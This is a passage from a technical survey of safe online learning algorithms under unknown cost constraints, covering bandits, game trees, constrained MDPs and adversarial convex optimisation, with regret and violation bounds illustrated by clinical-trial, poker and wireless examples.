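*Optimistic Safety for Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Constraints* (Hutchinson, Chen and Alizadeh, 2024) applies the same idea to utilities that an adversary may change each round. After each choice, the learner sees the whole utility function but only a noisy measurement of the costs of what it played. An ordinary online method picks a target from the optimistic set, and the algorithm scales that target down only as much as needed to reach the pessimistic set, then plays the result.

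The algorithm scales the target action instead of moving to the nearest certified point because scaling keeps the target's direction. The nearest certified point might lie in a direction the learner already knows well, so playing it would teach the learner little about whether the target is safe. Because the optimistic set changes as data arrive, the algorithm works in phases. It keeps the set fixed within each phase and restarts the online method with a new set once it has collected substantially more information. It restarts only about d·log T times, so the restarts add little regret. The total regret is of order d√T up to logarithmic factors, or d^(3/2)·√T for a version that needs much less computation.

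### Why exploring first is slower

The earlier approach was to explore first and optimise later. The algorithm in *Safe Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Safety Constraints* (Chaudhary and Kalathil, 2022) spends the first T₀ rounds playing small random perturbations of a known safe action. The safety margin determines how large the perturbations can be. The algorithm then computes a pessimistic set once from the resulting data and optimises within that set for the rest of the run.

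Exploration adds at most a constant to the regret in each of the T₀ rounds. Afterwards, the estimated costs are off by about 1/√T₀, so the learner stays about that far from the best safe action in every remaining round, which adds about T/√T₀ in total. The two contributions balance when T₀ is T^(2/3), and the regret is then also of order T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 over a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for a regret of √T.

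Chaudhary and Kalathil called it "an exciting open question" whether an algorithm could do better without additional assumptions. Sridharan and Yoo showed that it could, as did Hutchinson and colleagues. Their algorithms keep learning about costs while they optimise, mainly in directions where a good action might lie. An explore-first learner measures every direction equally, including those it will never use again.

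A small margin also means that the explore-first guarantee holds only for long runs. The minimum T grows as 1/λ⁶ because the margin limits the size of the perturbations and also determines how precisely the learner must estimate the costs. With a margin of 0.1, T would have to exceed about 22 million rounds even if every other quantity in the condition on T were 1, so the theorem would never apply to a clinical trial.

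### A good default makes caution cheaper

Regret depends on both the known strategy's margin and how much utility the learner gives up by playing it. The utility given up is the factor Δ in Δ/λ in the mixing calculation. If the standard treatment is almost as good as the best safe one, the learner can rely on it for longer with the same regret.

Genalti and colleagues make this explicit for utilities that an adversary may change. Their algorithm, SOLB, mixes COLB's choice with a known strictly safe strategy, and its regret bound has two terms. The first, which measures the difficulty of staying safe, is the square root of the sum, over all rounds, of the squared difference in loss between the known strategy and the best safe one. The second is the square root of the best safe strategy's total loss, and it would be there even without constraints.

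Suppose the known strategy loses 0.5 more than the best one in each of 10,000 rounds. The first term is then √(10,000 × 0.25), or 50, before constants and logarithms. If the difference is 0.05, the term falls to 5. If the best safe strategy loses 0.01 per round, the second term is 10 in both cases. Genalti and colleagues also prove a lower bound with two corresponding terms, so both difficulties come from the problem rather than from their algorithm.

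*Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade and Saligrama, 2025) treats the hard and soft thresholds with one method, which makes the drawbacks of the hard one easier to see. In Thompson sampling, the learner acts on a random guess drawn from around its current estimates instead of working out the most optimistic possibility. Here, the learner draws one random vector, adds it to the estimated utilities and subtracts it from the estimated risks, so a lucky draw makes an action look both more useful and safer. It then finds the best action under that guess by solving a linear programme.

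For the hard threshold, their algorithm S-COLTS moves this action towards a known safe one until it passes the pessimistic test. It has no violations, with high probability, and a regret of order

(1 + Δ/λ) · √(d³T)

up to logarithms, where Δ is now the difference in utility between the best safe action and the known one. For the soft threshold, R-COLTS needs no known safe action. It draws a number of guesses proportional to log T in each round and uses the one that promises the highest utility. Both its regret and its violation are of order √(d³T).

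So enforcing the hard threshold eliminates the violations but multiplies the regret bound by 1 + Δ/λ. With Δ = 0.5, this factor is 6 for a margin of 0.1 and 51 for a margin of 0.01. Exact optimistic methods must solve NP-hard problems, for which nobody knows a fast general method. Gangrade and Saligrama avoid these problems, which reduces the computation but increases the regret by a factor of √d.

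| Algorithm | What must be safe | What the learner sees of the utilities | Regret as a function of T |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPLB | expected cost of the strategy | fixed means, action played only | √T |
| SOLB | expected cost of the strategy | changing, action played only | √T or less |
| S-COLTS | every action | fixed means, action played only | √T |
| Scaling (Sridharan and Yoo) | every action | changing, all actions | √T |
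| Optimistic safety (Hutchinson and colleagues) | every action | changing, all actions | √T |
| Explore first (Chaudhary and Kalathil) | every action | changing, value and slope at the action played | T^(2/3) |

All six require a known strategy or action with a positive margin. The table leaves out logarithmic factors and any dependence on the margin or the number of dimensions.

### Does a known safe strategy assume away the difficulty?

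These algorithms all start with a strictly safe strategy. The zero-margin theorem shows that a learner may be unable to find one by itself, so a sceptic might say that the algorithms succeed only because somebody has already solved the hard part.

This is partly right, but the assumption gives the learner less than it may seem to. The learner cannot tell from a margin of 0.1 on the standard treatment whether the new treatment is safe. It still has to test the new treatment, and the margin only lets it do so without breaking the safety guarantee.

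Strictly safe strategies are also common in practice. Chaudhary and Kalathil argue that a real decision problem usually has a baseline action already in use, that its designers were often conservative, and that there is plenty of data about its cost. In some problems, doing nothing is strictly safe. A company that sends no notifications annoys nobody, so its margin is the entire threshold. For a hospital, whether doing nothing is safe depends on what the cost includes. Withholding a drug has no cost if only the drug's side effects count, but it may be the most dangerous choice if the untreated disease counts too.

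The reply fails when a hospital sets the threshold at the standard treatment's own risk, because the margin is then zero however cautious that treatment is. But the hospital can give the standard treatment a margin of λ by raising the threshold by a small amount λ, and the learner's regret is then of order √T/λ. No patient's expected risk exceeds the old threshold by more than λ, so the cumulative violation of the old threshold is at most λT.

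With λ = T^(−1/4), both quantities are of order T^(3/4) and therefore sublinear. For 10,000 patients, λ is 0.1 and the cumulative violation is at most 1,000. For a million, λ is about 0.032 and the violation is at most about 32,000. These totals are much larger than the optimistic learner's total, which is of order √T, but that learner could expose a single patient to any level of risk. An ethics committee that cares more about the worst risk to any one patient than about the total might reasonably prefer to loosen the hard threshold.

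The mixing formula uses the size of the margin, so the learner needs to know more than that the margin is positive. Suppose the hospital believes that the standard treatment has a cost of 0.4 when its real cost is 0.45. The learner starts with a weight of 1/6 on the new treatment. If that treatment has a cost of 1, the strategy's expected cost is about 0.54, which breaks the hard threshold in round 1. If the hospital underestimates the margin instead, the learner is only slower.

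If the cost of the safe action is unknown, Pacchiano and colleagues have the learner play only that action until its cautious estimate of the margin is at least half the true value. For a margin of 0.1, this requires a confidence width of 0.025, which takes about 2,950 rounds with a single 95% interval. A hospital with records of that many patients on its standard treatment can skip this phase. With a margin of 0.01, it would need records of about 295,000 patients.

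## Decisions with several steps, and tests on games

So far, the learner has made a single choice in each round. But a doctor usually starts a treatment, watches how the patient responds and then decides whether to change the dose. Bernasconi and colleagues posed the hard-threshold and soft-threshold problems for such sequences of decisions, which they model as a tree.

Each round follows one path from the root of the tree to an end node. At a decision node, the learner picks an action. At a chance node, nature picks a branch with fixed probabilities, and the learner sees which one. At the end node, the learner observes a noisy utility and a noisy cost for the whole path. The threshold γ applies to the strategy's expected cost over the whole tree.

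### When two safe strategies average to an unsafe one

Suppose the doctor can give the standard treatment, with a mean cost of 0.4, or start a new drug. Half of the patients who start the drug have an early reaction. The doctor then stops the drug, and the mean cost is 0.6. For the other half, the doctor can keep the dose, with a mean cost of 0.2, or raise it, with a mean cost of 0.8. The threshold is 0.5.

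If the doctor starts the new drug with probability p, and raises the dose with probability q when there is no reaction, the expected cost is

0.4(1 − p) + p · [0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × (0.2(1 − q) + 0.8q)] = 0.4 + 0.3pq

The earlier arguments assume that mixing two strategies also mixes their costs, which fails here because of the product pq. The expected cost is exactly 0.5 both when p = 1 and q = 1/3 and when p = 1/3 and q = 1. Averaging the probabilities gives p = q = 2/3 and an expected cost of about 0.53, so the average of two safe strategies is unsafe.

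The sequence form removes the product by describing the strategy differently. Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Opponents Subject to Utility Constraints in Extensive-Form Games*, use it for games. Each sequence of the learner's own actions gets a weight, which is the probability that the learner's choices permit that sequence, leaving out nature's part. In the example, the weights are s for the standard treatment, n for starting the new drug, k for starting it and keeping the dose, and r for starting it and raising the dose. They must satisfy s + n = 1 and k + r = n, and the expected cost is

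0.4s + 0.3n + 0.1k + 0.4r

Each coefficient is the probability of nature's moves along the path times the mean cost at the path's end. For r, it is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The cost is linear in the weights because no term multiplies two of them together.

Both safe strategies have r = 1/3, with n = 1 in one and n = 1/3 in the other. Their average has n = 2/3 and r = 1/3, which means raising the dose for half of the patients who start the drug without a reaction. Its expected cost is exactly 0.5. A doctor can get the same result by tossing a coin before each patient arrives to choose one of the two strategies, then following it from start to finish.

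Expected utility is linear in the weights for the same reason. An optimistic learner can therefore still find its strategy with a linear programme, and a cautious learner can still mix a promising strategy with a known safe one, as long as it mixes whole strategies instead of separate decisions. The rates for single choices, √T under the soft threshold and √T/λ under the hard threshold with margin λ, therefore also hold for trees.

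The sequence form also keeps the problem small. With 30 decision nodes and two actions at each, there are over a billion ways to fix an action at every node in advance, but only 61 sequences, including the empty one. Rarely visited branches have little effect on the expected cost. If nature leads to a branch in 1% of rounds, the learner has at most about 100 observations there after 10,000 rounds, but the branch contributes only 1% of its mean cost to the expected cost.

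A strategy can count as safe on average and still expose some patients to a high risk, as with the frail patients in the first section. Here, a patient who has reacted to the new drug faces a risk of 0.6 under such a strategy.

### Exploiting a weak opponent

Bernasconi and colleagues used games as their test case. A player who knows nothing about an opponent can guarantee a certain average result by playing cautiously, but a cautious player often wins less than they could against someone who plays badly. Opponent exploitation means departing from the cautious strategy to profit from the opponent's mistakes. *Safe* exploitation also limits how much the player can expect to lose by doing so.

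For example, in a very small poker game, each player puts one chip in the pot. The learner then draws a strong or a weak hand with equal probability, and the opponent can't see it. With a strong hand, the learner bets another chip. With a weak hand, it either folds and loses its first chip, or bluffs by betting. If the opponent folds to a bet, the learner wins one chip. If the opponent calls, the learner wins two chips with a strong hand and loses two with a weak one.

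If the learner bluffs with probability b and the opponent calls with probability y, the learner's expected winnings per game are

½ · [y + b(2 − 3y)]

The cautious strategy sets b = 1/3 and earns an average of 1/3 of a chip whatever the opponent does. A learner that always bluffs averages 2/3 of a chip against an opponent who calls only a third of the time, but nothing against one who always calls.

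Suppose the learner must expect to win at least 1/4 of a chip in every game. The cautious strategy has a safety margin of 1/12. Before the learner knows anything about the opponent, it can use this margin to bluff half the time, because it would still expect to win 1/4 against an opponent who always calls. Against the timid opponent, it already earns 5/12. Once it is sure that the opponent calls at most three quarters of bets, it can safely bluff with every weak hand.

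An opponent with a fixed strategy behaves like a chance node with unknown probabilities, so a game against such an opponent fits the tree model. Bernasconi and colleagues modeled games this way and ran their algorithms on a standard set of test games.

Games can be easier than trees with unrelated end nodes, though. Suppose the required winnings are 1/3, so that the cautious strategy has no margin. The learner can still find out how often the opponent calls, because it bets with all its strong hands and the opponent can't tell those bets from bluffs. After 166 bets, or about 250 games of cautious play, the learner can distinguish an opponent who calls a third of the time from one who calls at least two thirds of the time, with an error probability below 0.0001. This is the same kind of side information that made the two-action example easy.

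It would not help if the learner could also make a much larger bet that the cautious strategy never uses. As long as the learner avoided that bet, it would not find out how the opponent responds to it, and it could get stuck again.

All of this assumes that the opponent doesn't adapt. An opponent could fold often for the first 250 games and then call every bluff. A guarantee against every possible opponent protects the learner from this trick but restricts its play. In the example with a required 1/4, the learner could never bluff more than half of the time, however often the opponent had folded. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2023) works with a known lower bound on the player's result and extends the approach to approximate equilibria, which matter in security games where the defender may not have an exact equilibrium.

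### Limits on what the opponent loses

COX-UCB, the algorithm in the paper on utility constraints above, limits the human opponent's expected winnings instead of the learner's. People stop playing if they lose too often and get bored if they win too often, so the designers want to keep players' expected winnings between two limits.

After each game, the algorithm observes only the human's actions along the path the game took. It combines these observations into a confidence region for the human's whole strategy, keeps only its own strategies that respect both limits against every human strategy in that region, and picks one of these optimistically. For a single decision, the region after t observations contains every strategy whose action probabilities differ from the observed frequencies by at most 5·√(ln(3/δ)/t) in total. It includes the human's true strategy with probability at least 1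 − δ. With δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.1 after 10,000 observations.

COX-UCB respects the limits at every game with high probability and has sublinear regret. This does not get around the impossibility theorem, because the comparator in each game is only the best strategy among those already known from the data to respect the limits. The comparator therefore starts out as restricted as the learner, much like SafeOpt's reachable set. Bernasconi and colleagues say the same method can also put a limit on the learner's own expected result. The comparator would then have the same weakness.

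### Feedback at every step

A learner that sees costs only at the end of a path has many end nodes to learn about. If a path has five steps, each with two actions and two equally likely observations, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 end nodes. A learner that chooses at random reaches each one about ten times in 10,000 rounds. If it also saw the cost of each step, it would have about 5,000 observations of the cost of each first action.

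Pocelli (2026) studies this second situation, where a reward and a cost arrive at every step. The learner sees only a signal that depends on the true state of its surroundings. A driver approaching a blind turn, for example, can't tell whether another car is coming and has to allow for the possibility.

The thesis also tries to reduce computation. Earlier algorithms for constrained trees typically rely on linear programmes, which Pocelli considers inefficient. The new algorithm, CPD-FTRL, adds a penalty on cost to a method for finding equilibria in two-player games. In schemes of this type, the penalty per unit of cost rises when the learner exceeds the threshold and falls when it stays below, while the learner tries to maximise its reward minus the penalty. CPD-FTRL needs no prior knowledge of a safe strategy, so it belongs with the soft-threshold algorithms.

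Pocelli proves guarantees for regret and violation, but the experiments in the thesis compare two older algorithms. They were run in environments with one state, three layers or five layers, and in one with procedurally generated functions. The results show which of the two performed better, but provide little evidence of how CPD-FTRL would perform.

### Three levels of knowledge about safe policies

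In a Markov decision process, different paths can lead to the same state, and what happens next depends only on the state and the action. A robot that reaches a doorway from the left or from the right faces the same problem afterwards, so the learner can pool its data from both. But it usually has to learn how its actions move it between states.

In *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues study processes with episodes of L steps. Each step has a loss and a cost between 0 and 1, so an episode's total cost is at most L. The mean costs stay fixed, but an adversary can change the losses from one episode to the next. A policy is a strategy that assigns each state a probability distribution over actions.

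Products of probabilities cause the same problem for policies as for strategies on trees, and the solution is similar. A policy's occupancy measure lists the probability that the policy visits each state and takes each action there. Expected loss and expected cost are both linear in these probabilities.

How well the learner can do depends on the information it has about safe policies. The table leaves out logarithms and the size of the process. Here λ is the margin of the known policy and ρ is the largest margin of any policy, both assumed to be below 1.

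| Algorithm | What it assumes | Total violation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| SV-OPS | a safe policy exists | √T | √T |
| S-OPS | the learner knows a strictly safe policy and its expected costs | none | √T/λ² |
| CV-OPS | a strictly safe policy exists, but the learner doesn't know it | at most a constant of order 1/ρ⁴ | √T/ρ², plus a constant of order 1/ρ⁴ |

All of these bounds hold with high probability, and the violations count safe episodes as zero.

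SV-OPS is an optimistic learner. After each episode, it shifts probability away from choices with high estimated losses, then moves to the nearest occupancy measure that might be safe given the plausible costs and transitions. It observes losses only for the states and actions it visits, so it divides each observed loss by the probability of that visit. A loss it would observe in one episode out of ten therefore counts about ten times. SV-OPS uses the highest plausible probability, which keeps the estimates optimistic by making them slightly too low.

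Its regret and violation bounds are both of order L·|X|·√(|A|·T), up to logarithms, for T episodes of L steps with |X| states and |A| actions. Suppose there are 10 states, 4 actions, 5 steps per episode and one constraint, and the failure probability δ is 0.05. If the constant in front of the bound were 1, the regret bound, including the logarithms, would be about 40,000 after 10,000 episodes, when the largest possible regret is 50,000. After a million episodes, it would be about 450,000, when the largest possible regret is 5 million.

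S-OPS adds the mixing step from the last section. In the first episode, the highest plausible cost of an unfamiliar policy is L. If L is 5, the threshold is 2.5 and the known policy has an expected cost of 2, the learner can choose the unfamiliar policy with probability 1/6 under the mixing formula. It makes this random choice once per episode and then follows the chosen policy to the end. If it chose anew in every state, the probabilities would again be multiplied together, and the calculation would no longer guarantee safety.

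The √T/λ² in the regret bound is worse than the √T/λ that is possible for trees with fixed mean utilities. Stradi and colleagues attribute the extra factor of 1/λ to the learner updating one policy but collecting its losses while playing a mixture of that policy and the safe one. Their lower bound contains only 1/ρ, so it leaves open whether the square is necessary.

In the example with a margin of 0.5, the bound for S-OPS is 100 times the bound for SV-OPS. With a constant of 1, the S-OPS bound would be uninformative until about 100 million episodes. The algorithm may perform better than the bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The safety guarantee, however, applies from the first episode.

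### Finding a safe policy first

CV-OPS covers the case that prevented learning in the three-action example under the hard threshold. In that example, the learner didn't know which of two unfamiliar actions had a cost of 0.4 and which had 0.8.

This problem becomes easy if we allow a limited amount of violation. The learner plays action 2 for 116 rounds and checks whether its average cost is below 0.6. This identifies the lower-cost action with an error probability below 0.0001, and the learner plays that action from then on. If action 2 is the dangerous one, the test produces a violation of about 35. The total then stays the same whether the run lasts 10,000 rounds or a million, unless the learner chose the wrong action after the test.

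CV-OPS does the same for whole policies and several constraints. It goes through four steps.

1. One learning algorithm chooses policies with the aim of keeping costs low, ignoring utility. Another algorithm puts weight on whichever constraint is hardest to satisfy, so that the first concentrates on it.
2. After each episode, CV-OPS adds up how far the observed costs have been below the threshold. It stops this phase when the total is large enough that neither luck nor slow learning could explain it.
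3. It takes the average distance below the threshold, subtracts an allowance for error, and uses the result as its estimate of the margin. Its safe policy is a random choice among all the policies it has played in this phase.
4. It runs S-OPS with this policy and this estimate for the rest of the episodes.

The first phase must end because a policy with margin ρ builds up a total distance of ρt after t episodes, while the total CV-OPS requires grows only slightly faster than √t. The random choice in the third step is safe even if some policies played early were not, because its expected cost is the average of theirs. With high probability, the estimated margin is at least ρ/2 and no larger than the real margin of the policy found. S-OPS can therefore use this estimate, and all the violation comes from the first phase.

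"Constant" here means that the total doesn't grow with T, but it can still be very large. In the example with 5 steps, suppose ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05. The allowance for luck alone then keeps the first phase going for about 38,000 episodes, so a trial with 10,000 patients would end before CV-OPS had settled on a safe policy. The proven upper limit is over 9 billion episodes, even without the terms for the two learning algorithms. Stradi and colleagues note that a better algorithm in the first step would lower the power in this limit from four to two, which would reduce the limit to about 96,000 episodes.

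In a sufficiently long run, CV-OPS can have a better regret bound than S-OPS, even though it starts with less knowledge. The regret of S-OPS depends on the margin of the policy the learner already knows, while the regret of CV-OPS depends on the largest margin available. If the known policy has a margin of 0.01 and another has a margin of 0.1, the factor 1/λ² for S-OPS is 10,000 and the factor 1/ρ² for CV-OPS is 100. However, CV-OPS incurs violations at the beginning, which the known policy may have been meant to prevent.

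### A margin that shrinks over time

An optimistic learner can also use an unknown margin without a separate search phase by aiming below the threshold. In round t, it replaces γ with γ − ε_t, where ε_t shrinks as 1/√t. If no strategy appears to meet this lower threshold, it uses γ for that round.

For a single choice per round, the calculation builds on the soft-threshold bound. Suppose that bound limits the total excess of an ordinary optimistic learner to B√T. With ε_t = B/(2√t), the reductions also add up to about B√T, so they cancel the excess. The exception is the early period when ε_t is larger than ρ and the lower threshold may be out of reach. Working this out leaves a net violation of at most about

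B²/(2ρ)

For two actions with unknown costs and utilities, the main term of the earlier bound gives B = 15 over 10,000 rounds and 17.4 over a million. With ρ = 0.1, the limit on net violation rises from about 1,100 to 1,500, while the limit for the ordinary optimistic learner rises from 1,500 to 17,400. The first limit still grows slowly because B contains a logarithm of T. In exchange, the regret bound is larger by a factor of about 1 + 1/ρ, or 11, plus a constant for the early period.

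These figures limit only the net violation. The learner's uncertainty doesn't shrink evenly, so if it tries an unfamiliar action late in the run, that action's true cost can exceed the threshold by far more than the small ε_t of that round. The calculation therefore gives no comparable limit on V_T. For patients, CV-OPS offers the more relevant guarantee, provided the trial is long enough to benefit from it.

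## When costs change from round to round

All the guarantees so far assume that mean costs stay the same from round to round, including those that hold when an adversary changes the utilities. If mean costs can change, meeting even the soft threshold can require linear regret.

Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009), in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, let an adversary choose both the utilities and the costs, which means that any guarantee must hold for every possible sequence of rounds. They compared the learner with the best fixed strategy whose cost, averaged over the whole run, is at most the threshold. They proved that, in general, no algorithm can keep both regret and violation sublinear against this comparator.

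### A game the learner can't win

The proof uses a game with two actions and two kinds of round. One motivating problem is wireless transmission, where the goal is to deliver messages while keeping average power use below a limit, without knowing how busy the channel will be. We can rescale the game so that utilities and costs lie between 0 and 1 and the threshold γ is 0.5. We can think of action 1 as using as much power as the message requires and action 2 as using almost none.

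| | Quiet round | Crowded round |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | utility 1, cost 0 | utility 1, cost 1 |
| Action 2 | utility 0.5, cost 0 | utility 0, cost 0 |

The learner knows this table. It chooses an action without knowing what kind of round it is in, and finds out afterwards.

Suppose that 100 crowded rounds are followed by 100 quiet ones. Always playing action 1 has an average cost of 0.5 and earns 200, so it is the best strategy that is safe on average. If the learner plays action 1 in n of the crowded rounds, its net violation at round 100 is n − 50. It has earned n by then and can earn at most 100 more, so its regret at round 200 is at least 100 − n. The violation at round 100 and the regret at round 200 therefore add up to at least 50, whatever the learner does.

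| Plays of action 1 in the first 100 rounds | Net violation at round 100 | Least regret at round 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 75 | 25 | 25 |
| 100 | 50 | 0 |

A learner that plays action 1 throughout gets its net violation back to zero by round 200, but at round 100 it doesn't know that quiet rounds are coming. Mannor and colleagues require the average cost to settle at or below the threshold as the run continues, so the learner can't repeatedly go far above it and rely on quiet rounds to follow. Their adversary exploits this with a two-step rule.

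1. It makes every round crowded until action 1 accounts for at most three quarters of the learner's plays so far.
2. It makes the same number of rounds quiet, then returns to step 1.

If step 1 goes on forever, the learner's average cost stays near 0.75 or above. If step 1 always ends, then at the end of each cycle half of all rounds so far have been crowded, so always playing action 1 would have been safe on average and earned 1 per round. The learner has played action 2 in at least an eighth of all rounds and lost at least 0.5 each time, so its regret is at least 1/16 per round, however many cycles there are.

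Knowing when the run will end doesn't help. Suppose a run has 200 rounds and the first 100 are crowded. The learner has to play action 1 in nearly all of those 100 rounds, or it will have high regret if only quiet rounds follow. That uses up the total cost of 100 that the threshold allows. Suppose each remaining round is then crowded with probability 0.3. The best strategy that is safe on average plays action 1 about 77% of the time and earns a utility of about 162, while the learner ends up with 135 if it plays only action 2 in the remaining rounds. Each further play of action 1 adds an average of 0.65 to its utility and 0.3 to its cost. To match the best strategy, the learner needs about 41 such plays, which put it about 12 over the limit. In a longer run with the same proportions, these totals grow linearly with the number of rounds.

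### More data would not help

After each round, the learner in this game knows what both actions would have earned and cost. This kind of feedback was enough to make the earlier two-action example easy. The learner also knows a strictly safe strategy, because action 2 costs nothing in any round and so has a margin of 0.5. But neither a soft threshold nor a known margin is enough here.

Under the hard threshold, the learner could tell which action is safe from a few hundred observations, but it isn't allowed to collect them. In the wireless game it can collect all the observations, but it can't use them to predict later rounds, so whether it was right to save power in the first 100 rounds depends on the next 100.

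The result is worse if safe rounds can't cancel unsafe ones. Always playing action 1 exceeds the threshold by 0.5 in each of the 100 crowded rounds, so the comparator has a cumulative violation V_T of 50. For any learner, even one that knew the whole sequence in advance, V_T and regret after 200 rounds add up to at least 50, because the comparator gets some of its utility by violating the threshold.

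For a single cost constraint, Mannor and colleagues also found the highest target a learner can always reach. They plot the comparator's utility against the share of crowded rounds, then take the largest convex function that never exceeds that curve. In the wireless game, this function is a straight line that falls from 1 per round when every round is quiet to 0.5 when every round is crowded. If half the rounds are crowded, the target is 0.75 per round, or 150 over 200 rounds, while the comparator gets 200.

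### A comparator that is safe in every round

Most later work still requires sublinear regret but compares the learner with the best fixed strategy that is safe in every round. In *Risk-Aware Algorithms for Adversarial Contextual Bandits*, Sun, Dey and Kapoor (2016) extended the impossibility result to online convex optimisation and therefore adopted this weaker comparator.

In the wireless game, a strategy that is safe in every round can play action 1 with probability at most 0.5. It earns 0.5 in each crowded round and 0.75 in each quiet one, or 125 over the 200 rounds. Another learner plays action 1 half the time at first, then all the time once it detects that the channel is quiet. It earns almost 150, so its regret is negative.

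This comparator makes learning possible because the learner can permanently discard any strategy that has been unsafe in even one round. If the comparator only had to be safe on average, enough safe rounds later could make that strategy acceptable again, and the learner would then incur regret for having avoided it.

The guarantee can become very weak, though. Suppose only one round in a million is crowded. Always playing action 1 is safe on average by a wide margin and earns 1 per round, but the single crowded round limits the new comparator to a probability of 0.5 and a utility of about 0.75 per round. Over the million rounds, a learner could earn 250,000 less than that strategy and still have no regret. If no strategy is safe in every round, the learner has no comparator.

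In *Cautious regret minimization*, Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues (2019) proposed an intermediate comparator that must keep within the limit in total over every K consecutive rounds. Always playing action 1 qualifies for K = 2 if crowded and quiet rounds alternate, but only for K = 200, the whole run, if 100 crowded rounds come before 100 quiet ones.

### Putting a price on violations

RECOO, the algorithm by Guo and colleagues, is for online convex optimisation and uses the comparator that is safe in every round. In each round, the learner picks a point from a convex set, such as the set of all strategies. An adversary then reveals that round's cost for every point and how the utility changes around the chosen point. The cost and utility functions can be entirely different in the next round.

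RECOO chooses its next point by weighing utility, estimated from the last round, against two penalties, one for violating the last round's constraint and one for moving far from its previous point. As in other penalty schemes, the weight on the constraint penalty rises after every violation. But RECOO never lowers this weight after safe rounds, because a weight of zero would let the learner take large risks, and it sets the weight to at least √t in round t.

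Guo and colleagues prove regret of order √T and a cumulative violation V_T of order T^(3/4), which is 1,000 over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants. Sun and colleagues had already obtained these rates, but only for net violation. If the constraint is the same in every round, RECOO's total violation is at most a constant, even if the learner doesn't know the constraint at the start. The √T lower bound for fixed random costs doesn't apply here, because the learner sees the exact cost of every point after one round.

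For adversarial costs, it remained open whether both regret and violation could be of order √T without a safety margin. Sinha and Vaze, in *Optimal Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2024), showed that they can, up to a logarithm in the violation. Their method combines utility and cost into a single loss for each round,

loss of utility + λ·e^(λQ) · (excess over the threshold, or zero if safe)

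where Q is proportional to the total violation so far and λ = 1/(2√T). An ordinary gradient method then minimises this combined loss as if there were no constraint.

Over 10,000 rounds, λ is 1/200, so a unit of excess initially counts only 1/200 as much as a unit of utility. The price rises exponentially with Q, and the two count equally once Q reaches about 1,060. The comparator never pays this price because it is safe in every round. The gradient method's usual regret bound therefore limits the learner's regret R and its violation at the same time. After some algebra, and in suitably scaled units, Sinha and Vaze's bound becomes

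½·e^(λQ) + R ≤ √t + 1

after t rounds. Since the exponential is positive, R is at most √t + 1. And since R can't be lower than −t/2 in these units, the exponential can't be larger than order t, which means that Q is at most of order √T·log T.

The constants are fairly large. If the excess is at most 1 per round and we scale utilities the same way, the theorem limits regret to 202 and violation to about 4,240 over 10,000 rounds. Over a million rounds, the limits are about 2,000 and 60,800, so the limit on average violation per round falls from 0.42 to 0.06.

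These limits apply to a run whose length is set in advance. In a run planned for a million rounds, the calculation allows a violation of about 40,000 after the first 10,000 rounds, which is more than could occur. If a trial might stop early, the guarantee in *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2025) is more useful. It limits the violation after any t rounds to order √t, up to logarithmic factors, and the learner doesn't need to know how long the run will be.

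Sinha and Vaze tested their algorithm on 284,807 credit card transactions, of which 492 were fraudulent. A small neural network had to recognise legitimate transactions, subject to the constraint that it give every fraudulent one a high probability of fraud. If we pick one fraudulent and one legitimate transaction at random, the network ranks the fraudulent one as more suspicious about 92% of the time. This is a good result for a network that learns from one transaction at a time, but it does little to test the theorem. The theorem requires convex functions, and the network's functions aren't convex. Also, only the 492 fraudulent transactions could add to the violation.

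None of these results assumes a margin. Earlier work that reached √T for both quantities assumed one, and its bounds grew without limit as the margin shrank. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (2026) uses one framework to give nearly optimal guarantees without a margin for both random and adversarial costs. Its basic algorithm lets safe rounds cancel unsafe ones. For adversarial costs, a modified version counts safe rounds as zero when it updates the weight it puts on violations, so the guarantee applies to V_T.

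Computation also matters in long runs. RECOO solves an optimisation problem in every round, while Sinha and Vaze's method takes one gradient step and then projects the result, moving it to the nearest point in the learner's set. Projection can still be slow for complicated sets, so *Projection-free Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sarkar, Chakrabartty and colleagues, 2026) develops methods that avoid it.

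### Trading regret for fewer violations

When violations are more serious than lost utility, a learner may prefer to accept more regret to reduce them. Sinha and Vaze (2025), in *Beyond Õ(√T) Constraint Violation for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, give an algorithm with an adjustable parameter β. Its regret in d dimensions is of order √(dT) + T^β and its cumulative violation is of order dT^(1−β), both up to logarithmic factors.

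A strategy over three actions has two free probabilities, so d = 2. The table ignores constants and logarithms.

| β | Rounds | Regret | Cumulative violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 10,000 | 241 | 200 |
| 3/4 | 10,000 | 1,141 | 20 |
| 1/2 | 1,000,000 | 2,414 | 2,000 |
| 3/4 | 1,000,000 | 33,037 | 63 |

Choosing β below 1/2 has no benefit, because the violation increases and the regret keeps its √(dT) term. At β = 1, the violation bound grows with T only through logarithms, but the regret bound is linear in T.

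The algorithm replaces the continuous set of points with a fine grid and treats each grid point as an expert whose advice the learner can follow. With N experts, Sinha and Vaze obtain regret of order √(T·ln N) + T^β and violation of order T^(1−β)·ln N, up to logarithms. In d dimensions the grid needs roughly T^d points, so ln N is about d·ln T and both bounds grow with the dimension. The grid's size also makes the method slow. With d = 2 and 10,000 rounds, the learner must handle about 100 million grid points in every round, and each additional dimension multiplies this by 10,000. If the functions are smooth, meaning that their slopes change gradually, a gradient method achieves a similar trade-off without the grid.

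A learner may not always have to accept more regret to get fewer violations. Sinha and Vaze (2024) proved that regret and violation can't both be below order √T, but their proof uses problems with at least as many dimensions as rounds. With few dimensions, a simpler method can do better. The learner in Vaze and Sinha's *O(√T) Static Regret and Instance Dependent Constraint Violation* (2025) keeps track of the region of points that have been safe in every round so far. It takes a gradient step and then moves to the nearest point in this region. It violates a constraint only when a new cost function makes the point it has just chosen unsafe.

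In one dimension the region is an interval. A cut that leaves the learner's point a distance p from the new region shortens the interval by at least p, so these distances add up to at most the interval's original length. The total violation is therefore at most a constant, while regret is of order √T.

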